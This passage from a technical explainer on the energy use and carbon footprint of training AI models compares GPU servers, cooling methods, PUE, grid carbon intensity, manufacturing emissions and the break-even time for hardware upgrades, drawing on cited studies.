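For the A100 and H100, the formula gives the earlier ratio of 2.2 when R is 300 watts. As R grows, the ratio approaches 3.2, the speed-up.

In the FourCastNet comparison, four H100s used only 4% less energy than four A100s, but Huber and colleagues did not count fans, storage or network cards, so their result may leave out the same effect. If those parts drew another 100 watts per GPU in both servers, the A100s would have used about 177 kWh and the H100s about 158 kWh, a saving of 11%.

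Overhead is worst when most of a server's GPUs are idle. In the ResNet-50 runs by Huber and colleagues, the processors used 18.9 kWh, or 49% of the total, when one of four A100s was working, and 6.7 kWh, or 27%, when all four were. These shares imply totals of about 39 and 25 kWh, so using the whole server cut the energy for the job by more than a third. A comparison of a single new GPU with a single old one, each in a large server, would mostly measure the difference between the servers.

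### What an H100 server draws

NVIDIA rates its eight-GPU H100 server at 10.2 kW. Latif and colleagues tried to reach that figure in their 2024 measurements and couldn't.

| Load | Median server power (kW) |
|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 |
| Training a model based on Llama 2 13B | 7.92 |
| Stress test of the GPUs | 7.97 |
| Stress test of the GPUs and processors | 8.43 |

Even the heaviest test drew about 18% less power than the server's rating. Fully loading the CPUs added less than half a kilowatt to the GPU test. The training run, which kept the GPUs 93% busy, came within 6% of the measured maximum, so the stress test is a reasonable guide to the power this server draws during demanding training.

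Data centres plan their wiring around a server's rated power. The test laboratory supplies 70 kW to each rack of five such servers. Six servers at the highest measured power would draw about 51 kW, the same as five at their rated power, so each rack could have powered a sixth.

Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with power readings from MLPerf runs on up to 64 servers to build a formula for the average power of an H100 server:

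server power = idle power + β × log(x) ÷ (α + log(x))

Here x is the number of operations each server performs per training step. Idle power is 1.86 kW, α is 5.11, and β is 6.89 kW for transformers and 6.28 kW for convolutional networks (image models such as ResNet). As x grows, power rises quickly at first and then levels off.

The formula was more accurate than rated power for a run of GPT-3 on 64 servers, which drew an average of 7.67 kW each. Counting only the GPUs at their rated 700 watts gives 5.6 kW, which is 27% too low, and the rating of the whole server is 33% too high. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives about 7.2 kW, which is 7% too low. Its average error in energy was about 11% over all the runs used to build it, compared with 27–37% for rated power. On four other runs, the error was 5.4%.

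Four runs is a small test, and the formula is only meant for H100 servers that aren't lightly loaded. Newkirk and colleagues left out the small-batch ResNet run, whose GPUs were only 36% busy, because it distorted the fit.

They also estimated the effect of this error on a cluster of 20,000 H100s that trains for 90 days. The formula gives 7.3 kW per server and 49 GWh in total, while the rating gives 68 GWh. At the average carbon intensity of Iowa's grid, the difference is about 8,100 tonnes of CO2. Both totals are somewhat high because they include an extra 10% for power conversion losses, which the PUE of 1.1 already covers. With the PUE alone, the totals would be about 43 and 61 GWh, and the rating would still overstate the energy by 40%.

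### Disks, processors and memory

López-Rauhut and colleagues trained their vision transformer on an RTX A6000 and changed the other parts of the server one at a time, again measuring the whole server.

| Change | Effect on images per joule |
|---|---|
| Hard disk instead of a solid-state drive | −65% |
| Hard disk with data stored for sequential reading | Almost none |
| 32 GB of system memory instead of 64 GB | None |
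| Six other sets of processors, from 2014 to 2020 | Little, but +8% for one |
| A quarter of the bandwidth between processor and GPU | −3% |
| One sixty-fourth of that bandwidth | −47% |

The hard disk nearly tripled the energy per image. Training reads images in random order, and a hard disk has to move a mechanical arm for each one. In a separate test of small random reads, the hard disk read 0.7 megabytes per second, compared with 49 for the fast solid-state drive. When the data lay in order, the hard disk could read 239 megabytes per second. A format called WebDataset therefore reads long stretches of data and shuffles the images in system memory, which almost closed the gap without new hardware.

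A slow disk can also distort a comparison between GPUs. If two cards both wait for the same disk, the faster one loses most of its speed advantage and may draw more power while it waits. Checking that the GPU stays busy before measuring its energy avoids this problem.

The age of the processors hardly mattered. Only one set stood out, a Core i7 from 2016, which drew 65 watts while supplying the GPU with data, compared with 83 watts for the two newer processors in the standard server. These tests used different servers for different processors, so other parts may have contributed to the 8% gain. A model whose data needs more preparation could also depend more on the processor.

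Extra system memory helps only up to the amount the job needs. With 16 GB, the training did not run. López-Rauhut and colleagues did not test a server with all 24 memory slots full, where the modules' constant power draw could become significant.

Adding a second A6000 to the same server didn't improve efficiency when the total batch size stayed the same, and doubling the batch size improved it by only 4%. Sharing the server's overhead between GPUs therefore saves less than the simple formula suggests if each GPU gets less work or the processors have to do more work to supply both.

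The same server drew 80 watts when idle and 0.2 watts when switched off. The H100 server drew 1.86 kW when idle, or about 45 kWh a day, which is more than the 30 kWh it needed for the large-batch ResNet-152 run described earlier. If it spent one hour idle for every hour of training at 7.92 kW, idling would add 23% to the energy of each run. For the same amount of work, a faster GPU increases the energy used while idle, because the server finishes sooner and sits idle longer unless someone switches it off.

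### From the chip to the chiller

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and removing the heat affects energy use at three points.

A hotter chip needs more power for the same work. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leakage grows as the chip warms. The extra power becomes extra heat. If the chip gets too hot, it also lowers its clock speed to prevent damage, and the run takes longer.

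Inside an air-cooled server, fans push air over metal fins attached to the chips. Newkirk and colleagues note that a fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed. A fan at 80% speed needs about half the power it needs at full speed (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and one at 50% needs an eighth. Fans therefore use little power when the GPUs are lightly loaded and much more when they are hot. Liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air. In a liquid-cooled server, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and removes most of the heat.

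The building then has to get rid of the heat. In many data centres, chillers, which work like large refrigerators, cool the water, which is then pumped to the server rooms. Where the climate allows, outside air or evaporating water can do some of the cooling instead. Liquid cooling can also reduce the refrigeration needed, because the coolant can often be warmer than the air in a server room would have to be.

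### Air and liquid cooling compared

*Cooling Matters* directly tests the chip and server stages. Latif and colleagues ran the same jobs on one air-cooled and one liquid-cooled server, each with eight 80 GB H100s. The liquid-cooled server had cooling plates on its processors and GPUs and four fans, while the air-cooled server had eight fans. In a two-hour stress test, the liquid-cooled GPUs stayed between 41 and 50 °C, and the air-cooled GPUs ranged from 54 to 72 °C.

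The liquid-cooled GPUs were also 17% faster in that test, at 54 trillion operations per second compared with 46 trillion, probably because the cooler chips could hold a higher clock speed. Their server drew 6.99 kW instead of 8.16 kW. Being both faster and drawing less power, it did about 37% more work per joule.

The paper's headline figure of 17% doesn't apply to the training runs. In those runs, the researchers fine-tuned five language models and trained three video models. The table gives five of the eight results, with the energy saving calculated from server power and running time.

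| Model | Air-cooled server (kW) | Liquid-cooled server (kW) | Time saved | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.19 | 4.98 | 0.6% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.44 | 5.34 | 0.5% | 17% |
| Vita-CLIP (video) | 7.38 | 5.87 | 0.3% | 21% |
| EVL (video) | 4.44 | 4.05 | 5.0% | 13% |
| X-CLIP (video) | 5.98 | 5.89 | 3.0% | 4% |

Across all eight models, liquid cooling shortened training by 1.4% on average and lowered server power from 6.2 to 5.2 kW. The speedup may have little to do with temperature, because most of it comes from EVL and X-CLIP, which kept the GPUs only about 60% busy, and the two servers had different processors. On the language models, the air-cooled GPUs drew around 460–490 watts each, far below their 700-watt limit, so heat probably wasn't slowing them. Liquid cooling could speed up training more in runs that push the GPUs close to that limit.

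The saving in power is much better supported, at least for busy GPUs. On Llama, the liquid-cooled server drew 1,218 watts less. Only 148 watts of that came from the GPUs, whose power fell by 4%. Lower leakage would explain such a drop, though two sets of eight chips can also differ by a few percent for other reasons. The other 1,070 watts came from the rest of the server, probably mostly from the fans. The gap between the servers grew from 0.39 kW at idle to 1.17 kW under the stress test, which is consistent with fans speeding up as the servers get hotter.

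X-CLIP fits this explanation poorly. Latif and colleagues attribute its small saving to low GPU use, which lets the fans turn slowly. But the air-cooled GPUs drew only 7% less power on X-CLIP than on Llama, so the fans had nearly as much heat to remove. The different processors may have hidden part of the saving on X-CLIP, but they could equally have inflated the savings on other models, and the experiment can't distinguish between these effects.

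Latif works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment, and the test covers one server of each kind. Repeating the test with identical processors would make the 17–21% saving more convincing. The figures also leave out the building's chillers, which cooled both servers through the same loop of 20 °C water.

If the saving holds, the type of cooling can distort a comparison between GPUs. An air-cooled H100 server that uses 20% more energy than it would with liquid cooling would lose much of its advantage over a liquid-cooled server with older chips. A test that changes both the GPU and the cooling cannot separate their effects on energy use.

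Newer GPUs make such mixed comparisons more likely. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, the rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, uses liquid cooling, but Meta used air to cool Blackwell B200s limited to 750 watts and AMD's MI350X at 1,000 watts. Whether a GPU needs liquid therefore depends on the chip, its power setting and how tightly the rack packs its GPUs. Rubin is rated at 1,800–2,300 watts, about twice what Meta cooled with air, so liquid is the likely choice for it.

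### What PUE measures

PUE covers the last stage, the building. Averages differ widely between operators:

| Data centres | Period | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute survey, average | 2026 | 1.52 |
| Uptime Institute survey, respondents' largest sites | 2026 | 1.45 |
| Microsoft, Asia Pacific | July 2024 – June 2025 | 1.28 |
| Microsoft, worldwide | July 2024 – June 2025 | 1.17 |
| Google, worldwide | 2025 | 1.09 |

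The survey figures come from the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), and Microsoft and Google reported the others themselves. At a PUE of 1.52, cooling, power conversion and other overhead take 34% of a data centre's electricity, compared with 8% at a PUE of 1.09.

The survey average is probably too high for a large training run. According to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), operators of new large sites routinely report a PUE of 1.3 or lower, but the many older sites still in use raise the average. In the survey, 27% of respondents work in data centres more than 15 years old. A university's server room may well be closer to 1.52 than to 1.09.

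The operators' own figures are not fully comparable either. Microsoft counts only data centres that it owns and controls, not leased ones. Google writes in *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* that it measures its large sites throughout the year, once they run stably, and includes all overhead. According to an older Google page, *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, the company's average was 1.10, but it could have reported less than 1.06 for its best site under a common industry interpretation of the rules.

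Fans cause a more basic problem. They get their electricity through the server, so a meter counts them as computing equipment, although their job is cooling. Suppose the building uses 1.2 kW for cooling and power conversion for each of the two H100 servers training Llama:

| | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Server power, including fans (kW) | 6.19 | 4.98 |
| Building overhead (kW) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
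| Total (kW) | 7.39 | 6.18 |
| PUE | 1.19 | 1.24 |

The liquid-cooled system uses 16% less electricity for nearly the same work, but its PUE is worse. Server fans count as part of the computing load, the denominator of PUE, so removing them makes the unchanged overhead a larger share of that load. An operator could also lower its PUE by letting the server rooms get warmer, but the servers' fans would then run faster and total electricity use might rise.

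A low PUE can also mean higher water use. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, notes that using water on site often lowers PUE. It also finds that companies that design both the servers and the building tend to have a lower PUE, because they can choose servers that tolerate the temperatures their cooling provides. A landlord with many tenants has to cool whatever servers the tenants bring. Amazon Web Services, which does well in the comparison, paid for the research.

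### When the building matters more than the GPU

Moving from a building with a PUE of 1.52 to one with 1.09 cuts total energy by 28%, if the servers draw the same power. A newer GPU in the worse building therefore lowers total energy only if its server uses at least 28% less energy than the older GPU's server in the better building. The table shows this comparison for two jobs from earlier sections, with the older GPU in the better building. The figures for the second job are calculated from data sheets, assuming 300 watts per GPU for the rest of the server.

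| Job | Older GPU at PUE 1.09 (kWh) | Newer GPU at PUE 1.52 (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet on four A100s or four H100s | 132 | 176 |

| 10²² operations on A100s or H100s | 17,000 | 10,600 |

For FourCastNet, the more efficient building more than offsets the older chips' higher electricity use, and the A100s use 25% less electricity overall. Adding 100 watts per GPU for unmeasured parts would change the totals to 193 kWh for the A100s and 240 kWh for the H100s, so the A100s would still use less. In the second job, the difference between the GPUs is too large for the building to offset. Even with Google's average PUE, the A100s would use 60% more electricity than the H100s.

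The choice of building therefore determines which GPU uses less energy mainly for jobs that make poor use of the newer one. If the H100s were also in the better building, FourCastNet would need 126 kWh on them, only 4% less than on the A100s, while the 10²² job would need about 7,600 kWh, compared with 17,000 on the A100s.

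## When a newer GPU lowers total emissions

A newer GPU lowers total emissions if the electricity it saves would have caused more emissions than making the GPU did. That depends on the chip, how many hours it runs, and the grid that powers it. An efficient data center can cut a training run's electricity use by more than a quarter, but the choice of grid can change the run's emissions more than twentyfold.

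### Grid intensity multiplies the saving

*Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure*, by Verheyden and Eeckhout, lists recent average carbon intensities of electricity from Ember, an energy research group. The average is 29 grams per kilowatt-hour in Norway and 707 in India, where much of the electricity comes from coal. The table applies these averages to the 10²²-operation job, counting only the GPUs at their rated power.

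| Grid | Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | A100s (kg of CO2) | H100s (kg of CO2) | Saving (kg of CO2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 29 | 260 | 140 | 120 |
| United States | 384 | 3,420 | 1,890 | 1,530 |
| World average | 472 | 4,200 | 2,320 | 1,880 |
| India | 707 | 6,290 | 3,470 | 2,820 |

The H100s cut emissions by 45% on every grid, but they save 24 times as much carbon in India as in Norway. A100s in Norway emit about a seventh as much as H100s in the United States. Moving a job from the average US grid to Norway's cuts its emissions by a factor of 13, while the data sheets imply that upgrading from the V100 to the B200, three generations later, cuts energy use by a factor of 5.4.

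Moving a job is not always possible. *CEO-DC* (Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2025), a method for planning hardware purchases, notes that rules on where data may be stored, other regulations and the need for fast responses can keep work in one place. Fast responses matter less for training than for answering users.

The carbon intensity of a single country's electricity can also be uncertain. For the training of BLOOM in France, an earlier study used 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, used 90 grams for the same run because they included losses in the power lines and electricity traded with other countries. The higher figure raised the estimated emissions of the GPUs' electricity use from 24.7 to 38.9 tonnes. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues use 33 grams for France in a more recent year. On a clean grid, the choice of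 figure can change whether buying a newer GPU lowers total emissions, although it doesn't change which GPU uses less electricity.

### Two ways to count the same electricity

Two companies that use the same amount of electricity can report very different emissions. Under location-based accounting, a company multiplies its electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the grid where its computers run. Under market-based accounting, it uses the emission rates of the generators it buys from, so a contract for wind or solar power lowers its reported emissions.

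The current market-based rules are loose. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, explain in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* that clean-energy purchases have to match electricity use only over a whole year, and that the United States and Canada count as one market. A company can therefore count solar power generated at noon in one region against a training run at midnight in another. The paper also discusses a stricter standard that matches purchases to use hour by hour, which other researchers have found more effective.

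In 2023, Google's electricity averaged 366 grams per kilowatt-hour under location-based accounting and 135 grams under market-based accounting, which subtracts its purchases of carbon-free electricity. On the study's figures, training GPT-3 on Google's TPU v4 would emit 247 tonnes by the first method and 107 tonnes by the second, including a share of the emissions from making the hardware. On the newer TPU v5p, it would emit 208 or 89 tonnes. The accounting method changes the total substantially, but the newer chip's emissions are 16–17% lower either way.

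Location-based figures are better for comparing hardware because they don't depend on a company's contracts. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, which covers about 6,700 data centres, also uses regional grid mixes. It excludes green-electricity certificates because Öko-Institut considers them insufficient to guarantee a clean supply. With market-based figures, a company that buys enough certificates can report zero emissions from electricity, so no new GPU could show savings that offset the emissions from its manufacture.

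### What it takes to make a GPU

NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* puts the emissions from making a board with eight H100s at 1,312 kg of CO2 equivalent, or 164 kg per GPU. The figure covers emissions from the extraction of raw materials until the finished board leaves the factory, but excludes those from the electricity the board later uses and from its disposal.

High-bandwidth memory accounts for 546 kg of the total, more than the 332 kg for the GPUs and all other chips on the board. The cooling parts add 230 kg, and most of the remainder comes from assembling the board. NVIDIA commissioned the study, but it used supplier data for components that make up over 92% of the board's weight, and outside reviewers checked it against an international standard.

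Falk and colleagues dismantled a 40 GB A100 module, measured the chips inside and ground up most of the parts to find out which elements they contained. They estimate that making the module emitted 127.6 kg, or 141 kg with air freight and disposal. The processor and its memory account for just over 80% of the manufacturing emissions. The result is close to the 150 kg that the earlier study of BLOOM had assumed without such measurements.

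Schneider and colleagues report much higher figures for Google's TPUs, from 386 to 1,101 kg per chip, but they count more than the TPU itself. The 1,101 kg figure, for the TPU v5p, includes 585 kg for the TPU, 299 kg for its share of the host computer and 218 kg for its share of the data centre's construction.

Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues estimate emissions component by component. They use 1.5 kg per gigabyte of memory, the most pessimistic value they found, while NVIDIA's figures work out to about 0.85 kg. They also assign each GPU a quarter of a server's 1,780 kg of emissions. Their components add up to about 760 kg for an H100 delivered to the United States.

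| Estimate | Hardware | Embodied emissions (kg per chip) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | A100, 40 GB | 128 | Making one GPU module |
| NVIDIA | H100, 80 GB | 164 | One eighth of a GPU board |
| Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues | H100, 80 GB | 760 | GPU, cooling, transport and a quarter of a server |
| Schneider and colleagues | TPU v5p | 1,101 | Chip, transport, and a share of the host computer and building |

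The first two rows cannot show whether making an H100 causes more emissions than making an A100. The H100 in the table has twice as much memory, and its figure includes parts of the board that the A100 figure leaves out. The two studies also used different databases for manufacturing processes.

Estimates of a training run's embodied emissions can differ about tenfold depending on what a study counts. Two studies assume that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 57 million GPU-hours on A100s. Falk and colleagues count only the GPUs. They spread each GPU's 141 kg of embodied emissions over three years of constant use, which gives 5.4 grams per GPU-hour and about 300 tonnes for the run. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, also count the servers and estimate 3,300 tonnes, about a fifth of the run's total emissions.

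NVIDIA also divides a board's embodied emissions by the computing the board does in its lifetime. NVIDIA reports 0.66 grams per exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations) for the H100 board and 0.50 grams for the B200 board, both in 16-bit arithmetic. But the B200 board has 2.3 times the throughput of the H100 board, so if NVIDIA assumed the same working life for both, making the B200 board emitted about 1.7 times as much, or roughly 2,200 kg.

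These figures are far too low to use for a real training run. To get from 1,312 kg to 0.66 grams per exaFLOP, an H100 board would have to run nonstop at its sparse peak for about four years, or at its dense peak for about eight. Google's equivalent figures are higher, at 38–114 grams per exaFLOP, partly because they include the host computer and the building, and partly because Google divided by the operations its chips actually performed. Its figures imply that the TPUs averaged only about 10–22% of their peak speed over time.

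A more realistic figure for the H100's embodied emissions is about 2.2 grams per exaFLOP, which assumes six years of constant training at 40% MFU. The 10²²-operation job would then account for 22 kg of embodied emissions. On a grid at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, close to the US average, its electricity would add nearly 2,000 kg, so manufacturing would be about 1% of the total. At 0.03 kg per kilowatt-hour, close to Norway's average, manufacturing would be 13%. Counting a share of the server would raise both percentages.

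### How long a new GPU takes to repay its manufacture

Spreading embodied emissions over a GPU's life makes sense when both GPUs already exist, for instance when a developer chooses which one to rent. But when a developer who owns A100s considers buying H100s, the emissions from making the A100s have already occurred, whether or not those GPUs are replaced. Buying the H100s lowers total emissions only if their electricity savings avoid more emissions than making them caused.

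After some hours of work, the new GPU has avoided emissions equal to the hours, times the energy saved per hour, times the carbon intensity. Setting this equal to the embodied emissions gives the break-even point:

break-even running time = embodied emissions ÷ (energy saved per hour × carbon intensity)

At 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, an eight-GPU H100 board has to save 3,280 kWh to offset its 1,312 kg of embodied emissions. According to the data sheets, H100s take 7,020 GPU-hours to finish the 10²²-operation job and use about 3,990 kWh less than A100s. This saves 0.57 kWh per GPU-hour, or 4.5 kWh per hour when all eight GPUs are working. At that rate, the board offsets its embodied emissions after about 720 hours, or 30 days, of continuous use.

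The result is very different for the measured FourCastNet runs. Four H100s used 5.07 kWh less than four A100s over 421 GPU-hours. At that rate, a board of eight H100s would save just under 0.1 kWh per hour, so it would need about 34,000 hours, or 3.9 years of constant use, to offset the emissions from making it.

| Saving used in the calculation | kWh saved per hour by eight H100s | Break-even at 0.4 kg per kWh | Break-even at 0.03 kg per kWh |
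|---|---|---|---|
| Data sheets, GPUs only | 4.5 | 30 days | 1.1 years |
| Data sheets, with 300 W per GPU for the server | 9.8 | 14 days | 6 months |
| FourCastNet on four GPUs, as measured | 0.10 | 3.9 years | 52 years |
| FourCastNet on four GPUs, with 100 W per GPU for unmeasured parts | 0.36 | 1.0 year | 14 years |
| FourCastNet on 16 GPUs, as measured | None | Never | Never |

On the cleaner grid, the break-even times are 13 times as long. A board that saves as much energy as the data sheets imply would still offset the emissions from its manufacture well within its working life, but one that trained only models like FourCastNet would not, even after allowing for parts of the server that the measurements did not cover. The 3.9-year figure is very uncertain because it depends on a 4% difference that may not be real.

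The formula counts hours of work, so breaking even can take much longer in calendar time if the GPUs are sometimes idle. Suppose a lab owns eight A100s that are always busy, and its workload does not grow. At data-sheet speeds, eight H100s would finish the same work in a third of the time and then stand idle, so the board would take about 95 days to break even instead of 30. On FourCastNet, it would take 5.2 years instead of 3.9. Fewer H100s would suit this lab better because each would be busier.

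A new server lengthens the break-even time further. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues attribute 445 kg of server emissions to each GPU, which would bring the new equipment's embodied emissions to about 4,870 kg. At 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, the data-sheet saving would offset these emissions in 112 days and the FourCastNet saving in about 14 years. Including building overhead at a PUE of 1.2 shortens every break-even time by a sixth.

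The time the board takes to offset its manufacturing emissions also depends on the accounting method, even with the same chips using the same electricity. Based on the data-sheet saving, it would take 33 days at Google's location-based average of 366 grams per kilowatt-hour and 89 days at the market-based figure of 135 grams.

A buyer who owns no GPUs yet is choosing between two new products. At the speeds on the data sheets, about 25 A100s do the work of eight H100s. By Falk and colleagues' estimate, making 25 A100s would emit about 3,200 kg, more than twice as much as making a board of eight H100s. The H100s would therefore have lower total emissions from the first day. At FourCastNet's speeds, about 11 A100s would be enough, and their embodied emissions would be about the same as the board's.

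### Six years with one workstation

López-Rauhut and colleagues tested the same trade-off with hardware that small laboratories use. They used their measurements of the vision transformer to calculate what one server would have emitted between January 2021 and December 2026. The server began with an RTX 2080 Ti from 2019. In one scenario, its owner kept that card throughout. In another, the owner bought an RTX A6000 in 2021. In a third, the owner also bought the A6000, then replaced it with an RTX 5000 Ada in 2024. The owner updated PyTorch whenever a new version made training more efficient, and switched the server off when it had no work.

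The table shows total emissions in Germany. "Low" means that the daily work initially kept the old card busy 30% of the time, and "high" means 90%.

| Daily work | Keep the old GPU (kg) | Replace it once (kg) | Replace it twice (kg) | Replace GPU and server twice (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, low | 1,956 | 1,958 | 2,146 | 4,506 |
| Constant, high | 3,872 | 3,373 | 3,482 | 5,842 |
| Doubling every three years, from low | 2,844 | 2,589 | 2,704 | 5,064 |
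| Doubling every three years, from high | Too slow | 5,264 | 5,156 | 7,516 |

Buying a new A6000 GPU cut total emissions by 13% in a server under constant high use, but made no difference under constant low use. The purchase added 253 kg of embodied emissions in both cases. Over six years, the card saved 752 kg of operational emissions at high use and 251 kg at low use. It therefore took the full six years to break even at low use, and would have taken about two years at high use if the savings had been even over time.

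Electricity emissions fell by only 26%, less than the twofold efficiency gain from Turing to Ampere might suggest. The versions of PyTorch used in the A6000's first years probably limited the savings because they could not yet use all of the card's features. Testing both cards with 2026 software would have overestimated how much the purchase reduced emissions in 2021.

A second replacement, with an RTX 5000 Ada, added another 227 kg of embodied emissions and saved only 118 kg of operational emissions at constant high use. This is partly because López-Rauhut and colleagues count all the emissions from making the card against the three years up to the study's cut-off at the end of 2026. If the card stayed in service for six years and kept saving at the same rate, its operational savings would roughly equal its embodied emissions.

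Buying a new server with each GPU raised emissions by 51% at constant high use and 130% at low use. Updating PyTorch and turning the server off when idle were both free and compared well with buying new hardware. Without the PyTorch updates, the old card's emissions would have been 35% higher at high use. Leaving the server on all the time would have added 16% at high use and 64% at low use.

The result depends strongly on the country. In Poland, where coal supplies much of the electricity, GPU upgrades saved up to 1.2 tonnes with constant high use. Total emissions there were three to nine times as high as in Sweden, where embodied emissions outweighed those from electricity. In Germany, the A6000 avoided 752 kg, while making it emitted 253 kg. At the same use, the savings would not offset the manufacturing emissions on a grid with less than about a third of Germany's carbon intensity. By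 this rough estimate, the upgrade very probably raised total emissions in Sweden.

New hardware also looks best when measured by carbon emissions. In Germany, the GPU upgrades cut the water used to generate the server's electricity by 26–34% compared with keeping the old card. But making the hardware used over a thousand times as much water, weighted by how scarce water is where it was used, and one new GPU raised that manufacturing total by 21%. One upgrade also increased the depletion of metals and minerals by 10%, and two upgrades by 19%, with no savings during use to offset this.

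Falk and colleagues found a similar split for data-centre GPUs. Running the GPUs accounted for about 97% of the climate impact of GPT-4's training, but making them accounted for 94% of the toxic substances linked to cancer. The A100's copper heatsink accounts for only 4% of the emissions from making the module, but 80% of its use of scarce minerals and metals. An upgrade that lowers carbon emissions can therefore increase other kinds of damage.

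### Why CEO-DC finds savings of 75%

Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues find that replacing four-year-old AI hardware could cut its projected emissions by 75% in countries with carbon-intensive electricity. The saving is 80% for five-year-old hardware and 88% for six-year-old hardware.

These results follow largely from the assumption that energy efficiency improves by 43% a year. The researchers calculated this average from MLPerf results and other benchmarks for hardware from 2018 to 2024, using rated power where they had no energy measurements. Over four years, it compounds to a factor of 4.2, which cuts energy for the same work by 76%. The data sheets show slower progress. From the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024, 16-bit operations per joule rose by a factor of 2.9, a saving of 65% before counting any embodied emissions.

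The study's results for particular models vary widely. For each pair of chips, it calculates how much more work the new one could do for the same emissions as the old one, counting emissions from manufacturing the new chip and part of its server. The table shows some of these figures as savings for a fixed amount of work. The BERT rows assume Virginia's grid and a four-year life.

| Old and new GPU | Model | Work possible for the same emissions | Saving for the same work |
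|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and A100 | BERT | 3.6× | 72% |
| A100 and H100 | BERT | 1.7× | 41% |
| A100 and B200 | BERT | 1.9× | 47% |
| H100 and B200 | BERT | 1.1× | 9% |
| A100 and H100 | Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | 11.8× | 92% |
| A100 and B200 | Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | 20.5× | 95% |

Replacing a four-year-old A100 with a B200 therefore saves 47% on BERT and 95% on Llama 2. The Llama saving is far larger than any estimate from the data sheets for the same arithmetic, so differences in software, number format or cluster size between the benchmark entries probably explain much of it. For ResNet, Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues found too little improvement from the A100 to the H100 to justify an upgrade.

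The remaining gap between this study and the workstation scenarios comes mostly from how the hardware is used and what the percentages measure. CEO-DC assumes that every GPU works all the time in a data centre with a PUE of 1.25. López-Rauhut and colleagues consider one GPU in a server that may be off for most of the day, and they leave out cooling. If the server is off that much, it uses little electricity, so a more efficient GPU can save only a little.

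The two studies also calculate their percentages from different starting points. CEO-DC compares the new hardware with the future electricity use of the old hardware and leaves out the emissions from making the old hardware. The workstation totals include 994 kg from making the original server and GPU, which no later decision can avoid. Without those 994 kg, the single upgrade at constant high use would save 17% instead of 13%. This difference is small, so most of the gap between the studies must come from differences in use and in the assumed efficiency gain.

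*Green or Greedy?* (Baeuerle, Becker and colleagues, 2026) also studies break-even points for replacing GPUs, but across whole data centres. López-Rauhut and colleagues consider the study valuable but hard to apply to a single workstation. Results from a lightly used desktop card are also hard to apply to thousands of H100s that train day and night.

On a very clean grid, even a constantly busy data centre may save little carbon by replacing its GPUs. On CEO-DC's figures, replacing four-year-old hardware in France lowers emissions only if energy efficiency doubles at least every 63 months. Efficiency has recently improved faster than that on average, but the measured improvement for a particular model may be slower. For ResNet, it has been slow enough that hardware must be five years old, rather than four, before replacing it lowers emissions.

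For financial reasons, operators tend to delay upgrades that would reduce emissions. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues estimate that electricity savings pay for new AI hardware after about six years on average. To make a four-year cycle profitable, operators would need an extra incentive of $512 per tonne of CO2, compared with an average carbon price of $32.

### When use grows along with efficiency

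The calculations so far are for a new GPU that does the same work the old one would have done. But faster hardware often leads people to train more and larger models, which economists call a rebound effect. López-Rauhut and colleagues included a scenario in which the owner kept each new GPU busy 90% of the time. Compared with doing a constant amount of work, this added 4.7 tonnes of emissions in Germany and 8.9 tonnes in Poland over the six years, several times what the upgrades had saved.

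Across the whole industry, computing capacity can also grow faster than efficiency improves. CEO-DC's central estimate is that AI computing capacity grows by 60% a year while energy efficiency improves by 43%. At those rates, electricity use would rise by about 12% a year.

Verheyden and Eeckhout report that emissions per operation fell by a factor of 2.93 between Google's TPU v4i of 2020 and its TPU v6e of 2024, but the total emissions of the fleet they modelled rose by a factor of 5.98. Each new generation was only large enough to do the same amount of work as the first, but the older TPUs kept running, so the fleet did more work with each generation added.

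Much of the 5.98-fold rise comes from counting emissions over a longer period. The figure compares total emissions since 2020 at two points, six months after the first TPUs arrived and more than four years later. On the same data, the TPU v4i alone would have reached about 4.5 times its six-month total by then. The fleet's monthly emissions, with manufacturing emissions spread over the time in use, are a better measure of growth, and they rose by a factor of only 1.44. When Verheyden and Eeckhout also let the workload grow as fast as the computing used to train leading AI models, the cumulative total rose by a factor of 531.

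Morand and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They estimated the impact of training 234 notable AI systems and found that energy use and emissions rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025, even though GPUs became steadily more efficient. Emissions still rose when they simulated a 25% annual cut in the carbon intensity of electricity from 2019 onwards. They suspect a rebound effect, but their data show only that GPU efficiency and the size of training runs increased together. Developers might have built larger models anyway and used even more energy with less efficient GPUs.

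A training run with a fixed amount of computation still needs less energy on newer GPUs, as Morand and colleagues point out. On Google's figures, if a TPU v6e does work that a TPU v4i would otherwise have done, emissions for that work fall by 66%. Total emissions rise in Verheyden and Eeckhout's model because the new chips add to the old ones instead of replacing them.

Using less energy per run doesn't always lower a lab's total emissions. A lab that cuts energy per run by 45% will still use more electricity than before if it trains more than 1.8 times as many models.
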